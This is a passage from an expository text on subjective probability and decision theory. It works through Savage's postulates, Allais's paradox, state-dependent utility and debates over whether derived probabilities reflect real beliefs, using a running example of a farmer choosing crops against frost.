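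The method also assumes that she treats known and unknown chances alike. Suppose a newcomer finds a bet on frost as good as a bet on no frost. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which bet she gets, so her chance of the prize is now ½ in any weather. Under independence, the toss can't be better for her than either bet, and she must match frost at 50 balls and no frost at 50. But she may prefer the toss because it replaces an unknown chance with a known one. Daniel Ellsberg's urn example of 1961 made this preference famous. She might then match frost at 40 and no frost at 40, and her matching probabilities would add up to 0.8.

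## Savage's derivation of probability from preferences

Anscombe and Aumann's method works only if the farmer accepts the stated chances for the urn. Nine years earlier, the American statistician Leonard Savage had derived probabilities without assuming any chances. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) started from a person who can say which of any two acts she prefers. He proposed seven postulates about her preferences, P1 to P7, and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks acts by expected utility, with a probability and a utility function that those preferences determine.

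Savage knew that people often violate the postulates, and he thought them only a crude description of behaviour. He wanted them mainly as a standard of consistency, comparable to logic, for checking his own decisions.

### Ranking acts

An act in this theory is any assignment of outcomes to states, whether or not anybody could carry it out. Two states and the three outcomes 0, 60 and 100 make nine acts, but the farmer can perform only two of them. One of the others yields a full tender harvest even in a frost. An example in Schmeidler and Wakker's *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* (1990) has only three feasible acts, but its four outcomes and eight states make 65,536 acts in all. The proof requires a ranking of every act, and critics doubt that anyone can have sensible preferences about acts that nobody could perform.

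P1 requires her ranking of acts to be complete and transitive. Savage considered leaving some pairs of acts unranked, which would suit a person who feels undecided. He guessed that this would take away much of the theory's power without making it much more realistic.

The other postulates need some notation. Let "f ≽ g" mean that she finds act f at least as good as act g, and "f ≻ g" that she prefers f. For an event B, let fBh be the act that yields f's outcomes in B and h's outcomes elsewhere. The letters x, y, z and w stand both for outcomes and for the constant acts that always yield them.

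P2 says that, for all acts f, g, h and k and every event B,

fBh ≽ gBh exactly when fBk ≽ gBk.

If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the choice between them does not depend on what those outcomes are. For example, if hail would destroy either crop and a relief fund would then pay the farmer the same amount whichever she had planted, the size of that payment does not affect which crop she chooses.

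| | Hail | Frost but no hail | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tender crop, small relief payment | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Hardy crop, small relief payment | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Tender crop, large relief payment | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Hardy crop, large relief payment | 90 | 60 | 60 |

If she prefers the tender crop when the payment is small, she must also prefer it when the payment is large. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom has the same consequence when the chance of hail is known, but P2 applies even when it isn't.

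Savage introduced P2 through an informal idea he called the sure-thing principle. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next presidential election, and he would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win. He therefore buys it without knowing who will win. Savage could think of no other principle of decision, except possibly P1, that people accept so readily. He did not use this version as a postulate because "if he knew" would have brought undefined terms about knowledge into the mathematics. P2 avoids such terms by giving a meaning to "she prefers f to g given B", which is that she prefers f to g after both are changed outside B so that they agree there. P2 guarantees that her preference is the same whichever such change is made.

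Many writers now call P2 itself the sure-thing principle. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, objected that the businessman compares only two acts, while P2 links two comparisons among four acts. They thought his case better illustrated dominance, the principle that an act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. A person can respect dominance and still violate P2.

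P3 says that, unless B is null,

xBh ≽ yBh exactly when x ≽ y.

A null event is one that never makes a difference to the decision maker's preferences, and it will turn out to have probability 0. P3 says that if she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers it given any event that is not null. Savage considered an apparent counterexample, in which a man going on a picnic would rather buy a bathing suit than a tennis racket, but would choose the racket if he learned that there was no water nearby. He replied that owning a bathing suit is not an outcome in his sense, while a refreshing swim with friends is. P3 lets us use one utility function for all states, and together with P1 and P2 it implies dominance.

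### From bets to "more likely than"

Savage wanted to infer what people believe from their choices rather than by asking them, because he doubted that an answer unconnected to behaviour would matter to a theory of decision. He imagined a man about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. Someone offers the man a dollar if he picks an egg that turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs with fresh ones in any case, so that he has no other stake in which egg is good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one.

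This test requires that his choice does not depend on the size of the prize. P4 says that if x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then

xAy ≽ xBy exactly when zAw ≽ zBw.

Savage assumed that a farmer who would rather win a cow if there is a frost than if there is hail would make the same choice if the prize were a coin. He admitted that people might choose differently for a penny than for a dollar, because a penny is not worth much thought. To set this problem aside, he pretended that thinking takes no time or effort. He suspected that a theory that treated deliberation as another act to decide on would lead to an infinite regress.

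P5 says that she prefers some outcome to some other. Without it there would be no prizes to offer.

An event A is at least as likely as an event B, for her, if she finds a prize staked on A at least as good as the same prize staked on B. P1 to P5 make this relation a *qualitative probability*, which means that it has three properties:

- She can compare any two events, and her comparisons are transitive.
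- If D cannot happen together with A or with B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or D" is at least as likely as "B or D".
- No event is less likely than an impossible one, and a certain event is more likely than an impossible one.

The second property comes from P2. A bet on A and a bet on B both lose if D happens. Making both win in that case changes only an outcome they share, so her preference between them stays the same. The farmer also can't consider a late frost more likely than a frost of any kind, as Elliott's axioms would allow, because a bet on any frost pays whenever a bet on a late frost does.

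### Why a ranking of events is not enough

A ranking of events by likelihood may fit too many probabilities to determine the best choice. If the farmer distinguishes only frost and no frost, and considers frost less likely, her ranking fits both a 0.3 and a 0.45 chance of frost. She should plant the tender crop if the chance is 0.3 and the hardy crop if it is 0.45.

A qualitative probability on a finite set of states may also agree with no numerical probability. De Finetti had asked whether an agreeing numerical probability always exists, and Savage listed the question as open in 1954. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg answered it in 1959 with a five-state counterexample.

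To construct a ranking of that kind, suppose that the farmer distinguishes five kinds of spring, *a* to *e*, with weights 15, 3, 8, 11 and 24. Ranking every event by its total weight gives a qualitative probability, and dividing the weights by 61 gives a numerical probability that agrees with it. Now suppose that she reverses a single comparison and considers "*a*, *b* or *d*" more likely than "*c* or *e*", although the first event has a weight of 29 and the second 32.

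Her ranking is still a qualitative probability. It remains transitive because no other event has a total from 29 to 32, so the two events are neighbours in the ranking and can change places. The second property also survives. The two events have no state in common and leave none out, so there is nothing that one could add to both or take away from both. Yet she now makes these four judgments:

| More likely | Less likely |
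| --- | --- |
| *a* (15) | *b* or *d* (14) |
| *c* or *d* (19) | *a* or *b* (18) |
| *b* or *e* (27) | *a* or *d* (26) |
| *a*, *b* or *d* (29) | *c* or *e* (32) |

If probabilities agreed with these judgments, those in the left column would add up to more than those in the right column. But each column contains *a*, *b* and *d* twice and *c* and *e* once, so the two sums must be equal, and no probability can agree with her ranking.

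She prefers each of the four bets on the left to the one beside it, although the four on the left pay the same total in every state as the four on the right. P1 to P5 allow this, because she satisfies all five if the only outcomes are a prize and nothing.

One remedy is to forbid such patterns directly. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found an infinite set of "cancellation" conditions that do this, as Conder and Slinko explain in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. A ranking on a finite set has a probability exactly when it satisfies these conditions and de Finetti's axiom, the second property above. Savage instead enlarged the set of states.

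### Coin tosses and a unique number

P6 says that if f ≻ g and x is any outcome, then there are finitely many events E₁ to Eₙ, exactly one of which must happen, such that for every i

xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg.

In words, one can divide the states into pieces so small that changing either act to yield x in any one piece leaves her preference unchanged. For instance, if she considers hail less likely than frost, one can divide the states so that she still considers "hail, or this piece" less likely than frost, whichever piece one chooses.

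The postulate also excludes infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes, since it applies even if x is death. Savage remarked that nobody who would cross a street to greet a friend treats immediate death as infinitely bad.

Savage argued for P6 by imagining that the decision maker chooses a coin and tosses it many times. With enough tosses, any particular sequence of heads and tails is so unlikely that "hail or that sequence" would still seem less likely to her than frost. The sequences need not seem equally likely. De Finetti and the mathematician Bernard Koopman had assumed outright that one can divide the states into any number of equally likely events. Savage thought P6 easier to accept, although it implies their assumption.

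Suppose for simplicity that the farmer considers all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses equally likely, meaning that she does not mind which one carries a prize. Nobody has told her that the coin is fair. Exactly one sequence will occur, so her probability for each must be 1/1,024. The observer now lets her stake a prize on either frost or a set of sequences. She prefers frost to any set of 307 sequences, but she prefers any set of 308 to frost. Her probability of frost therefore lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or between about 0.2998 and 0.3008.

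Twenty tosses have 1,048,576 sequences and narrow the interval to less than a millionth. As the tosses continue, the intervals close in on one number, and any other number would eventually contradict one of her comparisons. Savage's general proof works the same way without a coin. He divided the states into n nearly equally likely pieces, counted how many of them together were no more likely than the event, and took the limit of that count divided by n as n grows.

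P6 also ensures that a more likely event always gets a strictly higher probability. Koopman would have objected, because he held that an exact point on a marksman's bullet hitting an exact line on a wall is more likely than an impossible event, although both have probability 0. Savage replied that a point and a line are idealizations, and that a dot hitting a band would have a probability above 0 however small they were. He regarded the choice between the two treatments as a matter of taste.

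The same comparisons yield conditional probabilities. The probability of frost given a clear night is the probability of both divided by the probability of a clear night. Savage took this to be the probability the decision maker would assign to frost after observing that the night was clear, and he relied on it to explain how people learn from experience. Ramsey had warned that the conditional probability may differ from the probability she would assign after the observation.

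### What P6 demands of a finite mind

Schmeidler and Wakker pointed out that P6 can hold only if there are infinitely many states. The farmer's table with two columns does not satisfy it. Frost is more likely than an impossible event, so P6 requires dividing the states into pieces that are each less likely than frost. The only pieces in the table are "frost" and "no frost", and both are at least as likely as frost. Combining the weather with ten coin tosses gives 2,048 states and 2²⁰⁴⁸ events, a number with 617 digits, and P1 requires her to compare any two of those events. Even then P6 fails, because each state is still indivisible. To satisfy P6 using coin tosses, she needs consistent opinions about every finite number of tosses.

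In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) described the decision makers of Bayesian theory, the tradition to which Savage's work belongs, as "maximally opinionated". No person has opinions about everything, and Bradley argued that rationality surely does not require it.

Finite alternatives to Savage's theory need other assumptions. *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* follows Ramsey's general strategy with only finitely many outcomes, but these must be equally spaced in utility. The farmer's outcomes, with utilities 0, 60 and 100, would meet this condition only if outcomes at 20, 40 and 80 were added.

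Schmeidler and Wakker instead held that a decision maker need not construct all the states and acts. If she is convinced that she could in principle extend her problem in a way that satisfies the postulates, she may assess probabilities and utilities directly. This is a good reason for the farmer to use expected utility when she makes up her mind, but a much weaker reason to say that she already had a probability of 0.3. A farmer who had never thought about coin tosses might have extended her opinions in several ways, each with a different number.

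### From probabilities to utilities

The farmer now has a probability for every event, so each act with finitely many outcomes determines a lottery. Savage next had to prove that she cares only about the lottery. Take two equally likely events, A and B, which cannot both happen, and two acts:

| | A | B | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act f | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Act g | 60 | 100 | 0 |

Acts f and g yield the same lottery. By P2, her preference between them does not change if both yield 60 instead of 0 in the last column. Act f then pays 100 if A happens and 60 otherwise, while g pays 100 if B happens and 60 otherwise. These are bets on A and on B for the same prize, and she considers A and B equally likely, so she is indifferent between them. Repeating such exchanges can turn any act into any other that yields the same lottery.

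Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument now applies. P1 supplies their completeness and transitivity axioms, P6 supplies continuity, and P2 supplies independence. To mix two acts with the same third lottery, one can keep each act's outcomes if some unrelated event happens and replace them with that lottery if it does not. The replacement is the same for both acts, so by P2 it cannot affect her preference between them. A utility function therefore exists. Savage acknowledged that his proof was essentially theirs.

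P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as a harvest that could have any weight. It requires that if f is at least as good as every outcome that g yields in B, then f is at least as good as g given B, and likewise with "at most as good". Savage constructed preferences that satisfy P1 to P6 but violate P7. They rank acts by expected utility plus a bonus for the chance of coming arbitrarily close to a best outcome that no act reaches. Pawitan and Lee noted that P7 also makes P3 redundant, citing a proof published in 2020.

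By Savage's complete theorem, her preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if she ranks acts by the expected value of a bounded utility function, under a probability that lets any event with positive probability be split into events with smaller positive probabilities. The utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. The probability is also unique, provided each outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage did not at first realize that utility had to be bounded, and was surprised when he and Peter Fishburn later discovered it.

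Schmeidler and Wakker observed that everyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies P1 to P4 and P7, but not necessarily P5 or P6. A person who violates P2 therefore cannot be maximizing expected utility, but one who violates P6 may simply have too few states to satisfy it.

### Allais's choices

Most criticism has concerned P2. Maurice Allais's best-known example uses sums of money and known chances, which one can represent as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

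| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they would rather be sure of a fortune than run even a small risk of getting nothing. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because the prize is five times as large and the chance of winning is nearly the same. Together, these preferences violate P2, because gambles 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and lowering that common prize to nothing turns them into gambles 3 and 4.

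No utility function can fit these choices either. If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring gamble 1 means that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000), and preferring gamble 4 means that it is less.

Savage at first made the same choices. Then he considered only tickets 1 to 11, since the other tickets could not affect either decision. Both decisions then depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he changed his mind about gambles 3 and 4 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man who adds a radio to an expensive new car because the extra $93.85 seems trifling, then realizes that he would not pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

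Pawitan and Lee asked why Savage did not change his mind about gambles 1 and 2 instead, since P2 requires only that the two choices match. His reasoning also assumes that tickets 12 to 100 are irrelevant, which his opponents deny. Those tickets matter to someone who values certainty, because they help make the prize in gamble 1 certain. Savage conceded that anyone who still held both preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the principle.

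### Probabilities without expected utility

People who make Allais's choices need not have strange beliefs. They can give every ticket the same chance of 1 in 100 throughout. They reject the rule of multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results. Savage's postulates cannot describe such people, because P2 contributes to the derivation of both probability and that rule.

Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, separated the two. They gave up P2 as a general requirement and strengthened P4. Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, with x ≻ y and z ≻ w. Their stronger postulate says that

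(x if A, y if B, h otherwise) ≽ (y if A, x if B, h otherwise)

exactly when

(z if A, w if B, k otherwise) ≽ (w if A, z if B, k otherwise).

Suppose the farmer prefers getting the better of two outcomes in A and the worse in B to the reverse. The stronger P4 requires the same preference for any two outcomes, whatever happens in the remaining states. Savage's P4 covers only bets, in which all the remaining states yield the worse outcome. In the exchange between acts f and g above, Savage therefore needed P2 to replace the 0 in the last column with 60. The stronger P4 makes this replacement unnecessary because it applies whatever the last column contains. It thus retains only the part of P2 that concerns exchanges between two events.

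With P1, P3, P5 and P6, this implies *probabilistic sophistication*. There is a unique probability such that she ranks acts only by the lotteries they produce under it, and she prefers any shift of probability from worse outcomes to better ones. She need not rank the lotteries by expected utility.

One rule that fits Allais's choices starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome and adds each step up in utility, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. Let the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 be 0, 1 and 2. Gamble 1 is then worth 1, and gamble 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and gamble 4 is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. Someone who follows this rule prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, and uses the same probabilities for all four.

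A farmer who followed this rule, with utilities of 0, 60 and 100 and a 0.3 chance of frost, would value the tender crop at 0.7² × 100 = 49 and plant the hardy crop. An observer who assumed that she maximized expected utility would wrongly conclude that she put the chance of frost at 0.4 or more. Unlike her choice of crop, her choices between bets for the same prize can reveal her probability even if nobody knows how she combines it with her utilities. Under her rule, a larger chance of a prize is always better than a smaller one, so she would still rather bet on frost than on 307 of the coin sequences, and rather bet on 308 sequences than on frost.

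P2 does not guarantee probabilistic sophistication either. The farmer who prefers firewood to cider only in a frost can satisfy P2, but she violates P3. Accordingly, Machina (2005), in *‘Expected utility / subjective probability’ analysis without the sure-thing principle or probabilistic sophistication*, treated P2 and probabilistic sophistication as separate assumptions and extended the standard methods of analysis to preferences that may satisfy neither.

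Machina and Schmeidler's postulates still imply that she has a probability for every event. The preferences in Ellsberg's example, where people favor known chances over unknown ones, are inconsistent with this and also violate P2. For such cases, Kopylov's *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains* (2003) derives probabilities for only a limited class of events, with one theorem for expected utility and another for probabilistic sophistication. A farmer who fits his theory could have exact probabilities for the coin tosses and none for the frost.

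## Whether the derived probability is what the person believes

If the farmer's preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, his theorem assigns her a probability of frost, say 0.3. She then chooses exactly as if she gave frost a probability of 0.3 and maximized expected utility, but she may not actually do both. She could make the same choices if things were worth more to her in one kind of weather than in another, or if she combined her beliefs and desires by a different rule.

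### Money that is worth more after a frost

Suppose the farmer does believe to degree 0.3 that there will be a frost, but food is expensive after a frost, so every coin is worth twice as much to her as in a mild spring. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that her harvests and winnings all come in coins, and that each extra coin is worth as much as the last. If a coin has a utility of 1 in a mild spring, a ticket that pays a coin after a frost has an expected utility of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and a ticket that pays a coin if there is no frost has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. She is therefore willing to exchange seven frost tickets for six no-frost tickets.

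An observer who assumes that a coin is worth the same in any weather will take these to be her odds and conclude that her probability of frost is 6/13, about 0.46.

The observer can't discover the mistake by watching her plant crops. Suppose the hardy crop brings 60 coins in any weather and the tender crop brings 100 coins only if there is no frost. She values the hardy crop at 0.6 × 60 + 0.7 × 60 = 78 and the tender crop at 0.7 × 100 = 70. The observer calculates their values as 60 and about 54. The observer's figures are always hers divided by 1.3, so the observer predicts every choice correctly while being wrong about her belief.

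The mistake matters to anyone who wants to use the farmer's opinion. Suppose a neighbour can plant the same two crops, and his coins are worth the same to him in any weather. He should plant the hardy crop if the chance of frost is above 0.4. If he trusts the farmer's judgment and infers her probability of frost from her bets, he will plant the hardy crop, although her actual belief about frost favours the tender one.

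Comparing frost with an urn doesn't help if the prize is a coin. A bet on 46 winning balls in 100 has an expected utility of 0.46 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1), which is about 0.6, so she matches frost at about 46 balls. The matching method worked earlier because the value of the prize did not depend on the weather. If the observer doesn't know how the value of a coin varies, her bets fit almost any belief:

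| Value of a coin after a frost, compared with a mild spring | Belief in frost that fits her bets |
| --- | --- |
| Half as much | 0.63 |
| The same | 0.46 |
| Twice as much | 0.30 |
| Ten times as much | 0.08 |

Her choices reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state. The economist Edi Karni has often shown this with algebra. Suppose a probability and a utility fit someone's choices, and we pick a positive number for each state. If we divide the utilities in each state by its number, multiply the state's probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the new pair fits the same choices. With 2 for frost and 1 for no frost, this turns the farmer's own description into the observer's.

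### Aumann's letter to Savage

The best-known case of this kind comes from Robert Aumann's correspondence with Savage, which includes *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). A man's wife is gravely ill, and an operation will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) made the husband a surgeon whose wife wants his opinion of the operation. He then worked out what a decision theorist could learn from the husband's bets under different assumptions about how the husband would take her death.

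Suppose he gives the operation an even chance of success. If he would enjoy everything half as much after her death, a coin is worth 1 to him if she lives and ½ if she dies. His bets then suggest a probability of success of 1 ÷ (1 + ½), or about 0.67. If her death would make him indifferent to money, he will pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if the operation fails, so he will appear certain that she will live. In both cases he satisfies all of Savage's postulates.

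The postulates do exclude some reactions. Suppose that the husband would become more cautious as a widower, so that his utility for money would be the square root of the amount instead of the amount itself. Let A be an event with probability 0.1 that can happen only if the operation succeeds. He would rather win 100 on A than on the operation's failure, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. But he would rather win 9 on the failure, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The event he prefers to bet on depends on the size of the prize, which P4 forbids. If he would instead become an ascetic who preferred less money to more, he would violate P3. The postulates allow his utilities to differ between the two states only if his utilities in one state are a rescaled copy of those in the other, or are the same for every prize.

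Savage's result therefore gives a unique probability only relative to a choice of utility function. If the husband's preferences satisfy the postulates, he can be described as having the same utilities in every state, and exactly one probability goes with that description. But the postulates do not guarantee that the description is correct. According to Baccelli, if we do not assume that utilities are the same in every state, all we can safely conclude about someone's beliefs is that she gives a probability above 0 to any event that makes a difference to her preferences.

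Describing the outcomes more fully would give each a single utility, but the observer could then no longer use Savage's method to find out which event the person thinks likelier. Savage said much the same about the man who buys a bathing suit, that the outcomes had been badly described, and Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports a rule of the philosopher James Joyce that a description of an outcome should include everything that might matter to the person. On that rule "a coin after a frost" and "a coin in a mild spring" are different outcomes. Savage's method requires the observer to stake the same prize on frost and on no frost, which is impossible here because nobody can receive a coin after a frost in a spring without one.

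### Finding out what a coin is worth in each state

The observer needs another way to compare the value of a coin after a frost with its value in a mild spring. One way is to ask the farmer to imagine that an urn decides the weather, with frost on 50 balls out of 100. If she would then be indifferent between a ticket that pays one coin after a frost and a ticket that pays two coins if there is none, a coin is worth twice as much to her after a frost, because the urn makes the two kinds of weather equally likely. Combining this ratio with her real bets gives a probability of 0.3.

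Such preferences are hypothetical, since nobody can offer her an urn that controls the weather, and none of her choices can correct a careless answer. A theorem by Karni and David Schmeidler uses preferences that extend beyond choices to identify beliefs, and Baccelli argued that every complete solution must do the same. This is a serious drawback for an economist who wanted to infer beliefs from choices because choices are observable. If an observer has to rely on what she says about hypothetical weather, he could simply ask her how likely she thinks frost is. Economists have avoided that question because people may not be ready to act on the opinions they report.

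Another method uses acts that influence which state occurs. Suppose the farmer has heaters that cost nothing to run and make frost on the field less likely. She will run them if she prefers a mild spring, with whatever she would receive in it, to a frost, with whatever she would receive after it. The observer promises her coins if there is a frost, and raises the amount until she no longer cares whether the heaters are on. The observer then promises her two more coins if there is no frost, and she wants the heaters on again. If adding one coin to the frost payment makes her indifferent again, that coin is worth as much to her after a frost as the two coins are in a mild spring.

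This evidence comes from real choices, but it covers only events she can influence, and she can't warm the whole valley. Real heaters also use fuel, so the observer would have to separate the cost of running them from the value of preventing frost. A farmer with heaters and a large bet on frost also has a reason to leave the heaters off, which makes her ordinary bets harder to interpret. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Jacques Drèze, who printed Aumann's letter as an appendix to one of his essays, studied moral hazard together with state-dependent utility.

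### The same choices from other beliefs

Suppose the observer has determined the farmer's utilities, and that they do not depend on the weather. Her choices are still consistent with other beliefs if she combines those beliefs with her utilities by a rule other than maximizing expected utility. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, cites an example by the philosopher Lyle Zynda (2000) of someone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability and who does not maximize expected utility relative to them, but who has the same preferences as someone who obeys those laws and maximizes expected utility.

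Such a person might measure belief on a scale from 1 to 10. Let her belief in an event be b = 9p + 1, where p is the probability that Savage's method would give her. If p is 0.3 for frost, her belief in frost is 3.7 and her belief in no frost is 7.3. These add up to 11, although her belief in something certain is 10. To value an act, she multiplies its utility in each state by her belief in that state, adds the results, and subtracts the sum of the utilities.

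| | Beliefs times utilities | Sum of the utilities | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardy crop | 3.7 × 60 + 7.3 × 60 = 660 | 120 | 540 |
| Tender crop | 3.7 × 0 + 7.3 × 100 = 730 | 100 | 630 |

The values are nine times the expected utilities of 60 and 70. The same ratio holds for every act, so she always chooses like an expected utility maximizer whose degree of belief in frost is 0.3. We therefore cannot tell from any bet she makes which description is right.

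In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argued that decision theory cannot rest on representation theorems, because a description can fit someone's choices without describing her mind. A cash machine's behavior fits the description of a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. Similarly, if Sherlock Holmes maximized expected utility, then took on Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow kept his old preferences, the theorem would give him the same probabilities as before, even though they would no longer match his beliefs.

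The theorem reveals a person's beliefs only with the help of another premise. That premise could be the factual claim that people satisfy the axioms and that the resulting numbers are their degrees of belief. But people make Allais's choices, which violate the axioms, and many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. Meacham and Weisberg argue that it does not help much to say the claim is approximately true, because rival theories approximate people's choices better. The weaker claim that people tend to stake more on what they think is more likely survives these objections, but it was common knowledge before anyone proved a theorem.

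A more cautious premise is that if someone's preferences satisfied the axioms, the derived probabilities would be her degrees of belief. There is no evidence for or against this, because nobody has studied such a person. She might have arrived at the same preferences without those degrees of belief, by a rule like Zynda's or through state-dependent utilities.

One could also define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem yields. The premise is then true by definition, but a farmer who makes Allais's choices has no degrees of belief. Anyone who does have degrees of belief automatically maximizes expected utility, so there is no point in advising them to do it.

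The evidence from Allais's choices is the weaker part of this case, because Machina and Schmeidler derived probabilities for people who make those choices. The argument from rival descriptions, however, applies to their theorem as much as to Savage's.

It also limits a popular argument that people *ought* to have probabilistic beliefs because their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. At most, the argument shows that people ought to choose as if they had such beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg imagined a man, Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the glass of whisky in front of him. He could pour it down the sink and still meet that requirement, as long as his behaviour fitted a puritan's utilities.

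The philosopher David Christensen tried to repair the argument with a norm that someone who is more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize staked on B. Meacham and Weisberg replied that this norm constrains only the order of her degrees of belief. Suppose her degree of belief in an event with derived probability p is 1/(1 − p) − 2. It is about −0.57 for frost, 1.33 for no frost, −1 for something impossible and infinite for something certain. These degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, but they satisfy the norm because they rank events exactly as p does.

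### Whether the difference is only one of scale

Perhaps these numbers describe the same state of mind in different units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. That is plausible for 9p + 1, which multiplies every difference by nine. It is harder to accept for 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns the step from 0.98 to 0.99 into 50 units and the step from 0.01 to 0.02 into about a hundredth of a unit. If this function also describes the same state of mind, only the order of the farmer's beliefs is real. Zynda, as Meacham and Weisberg read him, accepted this conclusion.

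They objected that a ranking of events by likelihood captures too little of what a person believes. We use how much likelier a person finds one event than another to explain why she makes one choice without thinking and hesitates over another. We also compare how confident two people are of the same thing, which a separate ranking for each person cannot express.

The objection about magnitudes is less serious for someone with many opinions. In the example of the ten coin tosses, the farmer finds frost about as likely as 307 of 1,024 equally likely sequences, and no frost about as likely as 717. These are only comparisons, but together they show that she thinks no frost is more than twice as likely as frost. A farmer who has compared frost only with no frost has no such magnitudes to recover.

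Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised a different difficulty in 2007. They imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent among all outcomes. He may still think frost is less likely than not, but he has no preference between any two bets, so his preferences fit every probability equally well. If degrees of belief consisted only of preferences, he would have no degrees of belief. Ramsey might have answered that the monk has a disposition to bet that would show if he came to want something. But this answer assumes that his beliefs would stay the same, and a monk who began to care about harvests might also change his mind about the weather.

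### Summary, interpretation or mental state

Some decision theorists accept that the probability does not describe what anyone believes. On the view Thoma calls constructivism, probabilities and utilities are a convenient way to represent preferences, and Thoma notes that they give a simpler and more unified account of those preferences. For example, Schmeidler and Wakker's case with eight states and four outcomes had 65,536 acts. If someone ranks them all by expected utility, seven probabilities and two utilities are enough to reconstruct the whole ranking, since the eighth probability and the other two utilities follow by convention.

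On this view, the observer made no mistake about the farmer whose coins double in value. Her choices fit a frost probability of 6/13 if a coin is worth the same to her with or without frost, and 0.3 if it is worth twice as much with frost. The first description is simpler. Baccelli doubted that simplicity can settle the matter, because insurance economists routinely assume, without particular trouble, that the value of money depends on a person's health. Also, a neighbour who wants to know how likely she thinks frost is can't learn that from a summary of what she does with her own coins.

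Interpretivists hold that a person's beliefs and desires are whatever best makes sense of their behaviour. Buchak traces the idea from Ramsey to the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Lewis held that rational agents maximize expected utility given their beliefs and desires, and he considered this close to true by definition. Buchak points out that people would then be unintelligible whenever they violated the theory. They often do violate it, yet we understand one another fairly well. Her solution is to interpret a person's preferences as a whole. If a woman usually gets up at seven to run but sometimes oversleeps, we say she prefers to exercise in the morning and treat the exceptions as lapses.

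An interpretation of the whole person can also draw on more than bets. If the farmer tells her children that frost is unlikely, and worries mainly about the price of bread if it comes, then a probability of 0.3, with coins worth more to her in a frost, makes better sense of her than 0.46. But the conclusion depends heavily on what "best" means, as a formal treatment of the idea shows. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that treating something as having beliefs and goals is a stance an observer may take. The paper considers any system that receives inputs and produces outputs, such as an animal, a robot or a thermostat. An interpretation attributes to the system a belief about the environment it is in and a goal of bringing about some event. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour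 makes that event as probable as possible in that environment.

McGregor and colleagues proved that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, and that most have several. Some are trivial, because if the system's behaviour makes no difference to the event, anything it does is optimal. They regarded having several interpretations as a strength, because it leaves the observer a choice about how to take the intentional stance. But an interpretivist who wants to know what the farmer believes needs more than optimal behaviour, and has to use simplicity, the farmer's evidence or her testimony to rule out the other interpretations.

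Realists about belief hold that the farmer's confidence in frost is a mental state that helps cause her choices, and that her choices measure it imperfectly. On this view, preference is only one of its effects. Christensen pointed out that beliefs are also connected with emotions, which can interfere with their effect on action. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Realism allows the farmer and the monk to have beliefs that no bet reveals, but it leaves open how precise those beliefs are. Meacham and Weisberg thought that only empirical psychology could settle whether a numerical notion of belief is viable.

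### Probabilities for people who are partly irrational

If only people who satisfy the axioms had probabilities, decision theory could never give useful advice. Those people already prefer what the theory would recommend, and anyone else would have no expected utility to calculate. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) addresses this problem by deriving a precise probability from only a person's choices between bets that offer the same two prizes.

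Neth kept Savage's P4 and P5, so the size of the prize must not affect which event she bets on, and she must prefer some outcome to another. The other postulates became much weaker:

- Her preferences must be complete and transitive among bets with the same two prizes, but need not be elsewhere.
- She must find the better prize for certain at least as good as any bet that might pay the worse one, and any such bet at least as good as the worse prize for certain.
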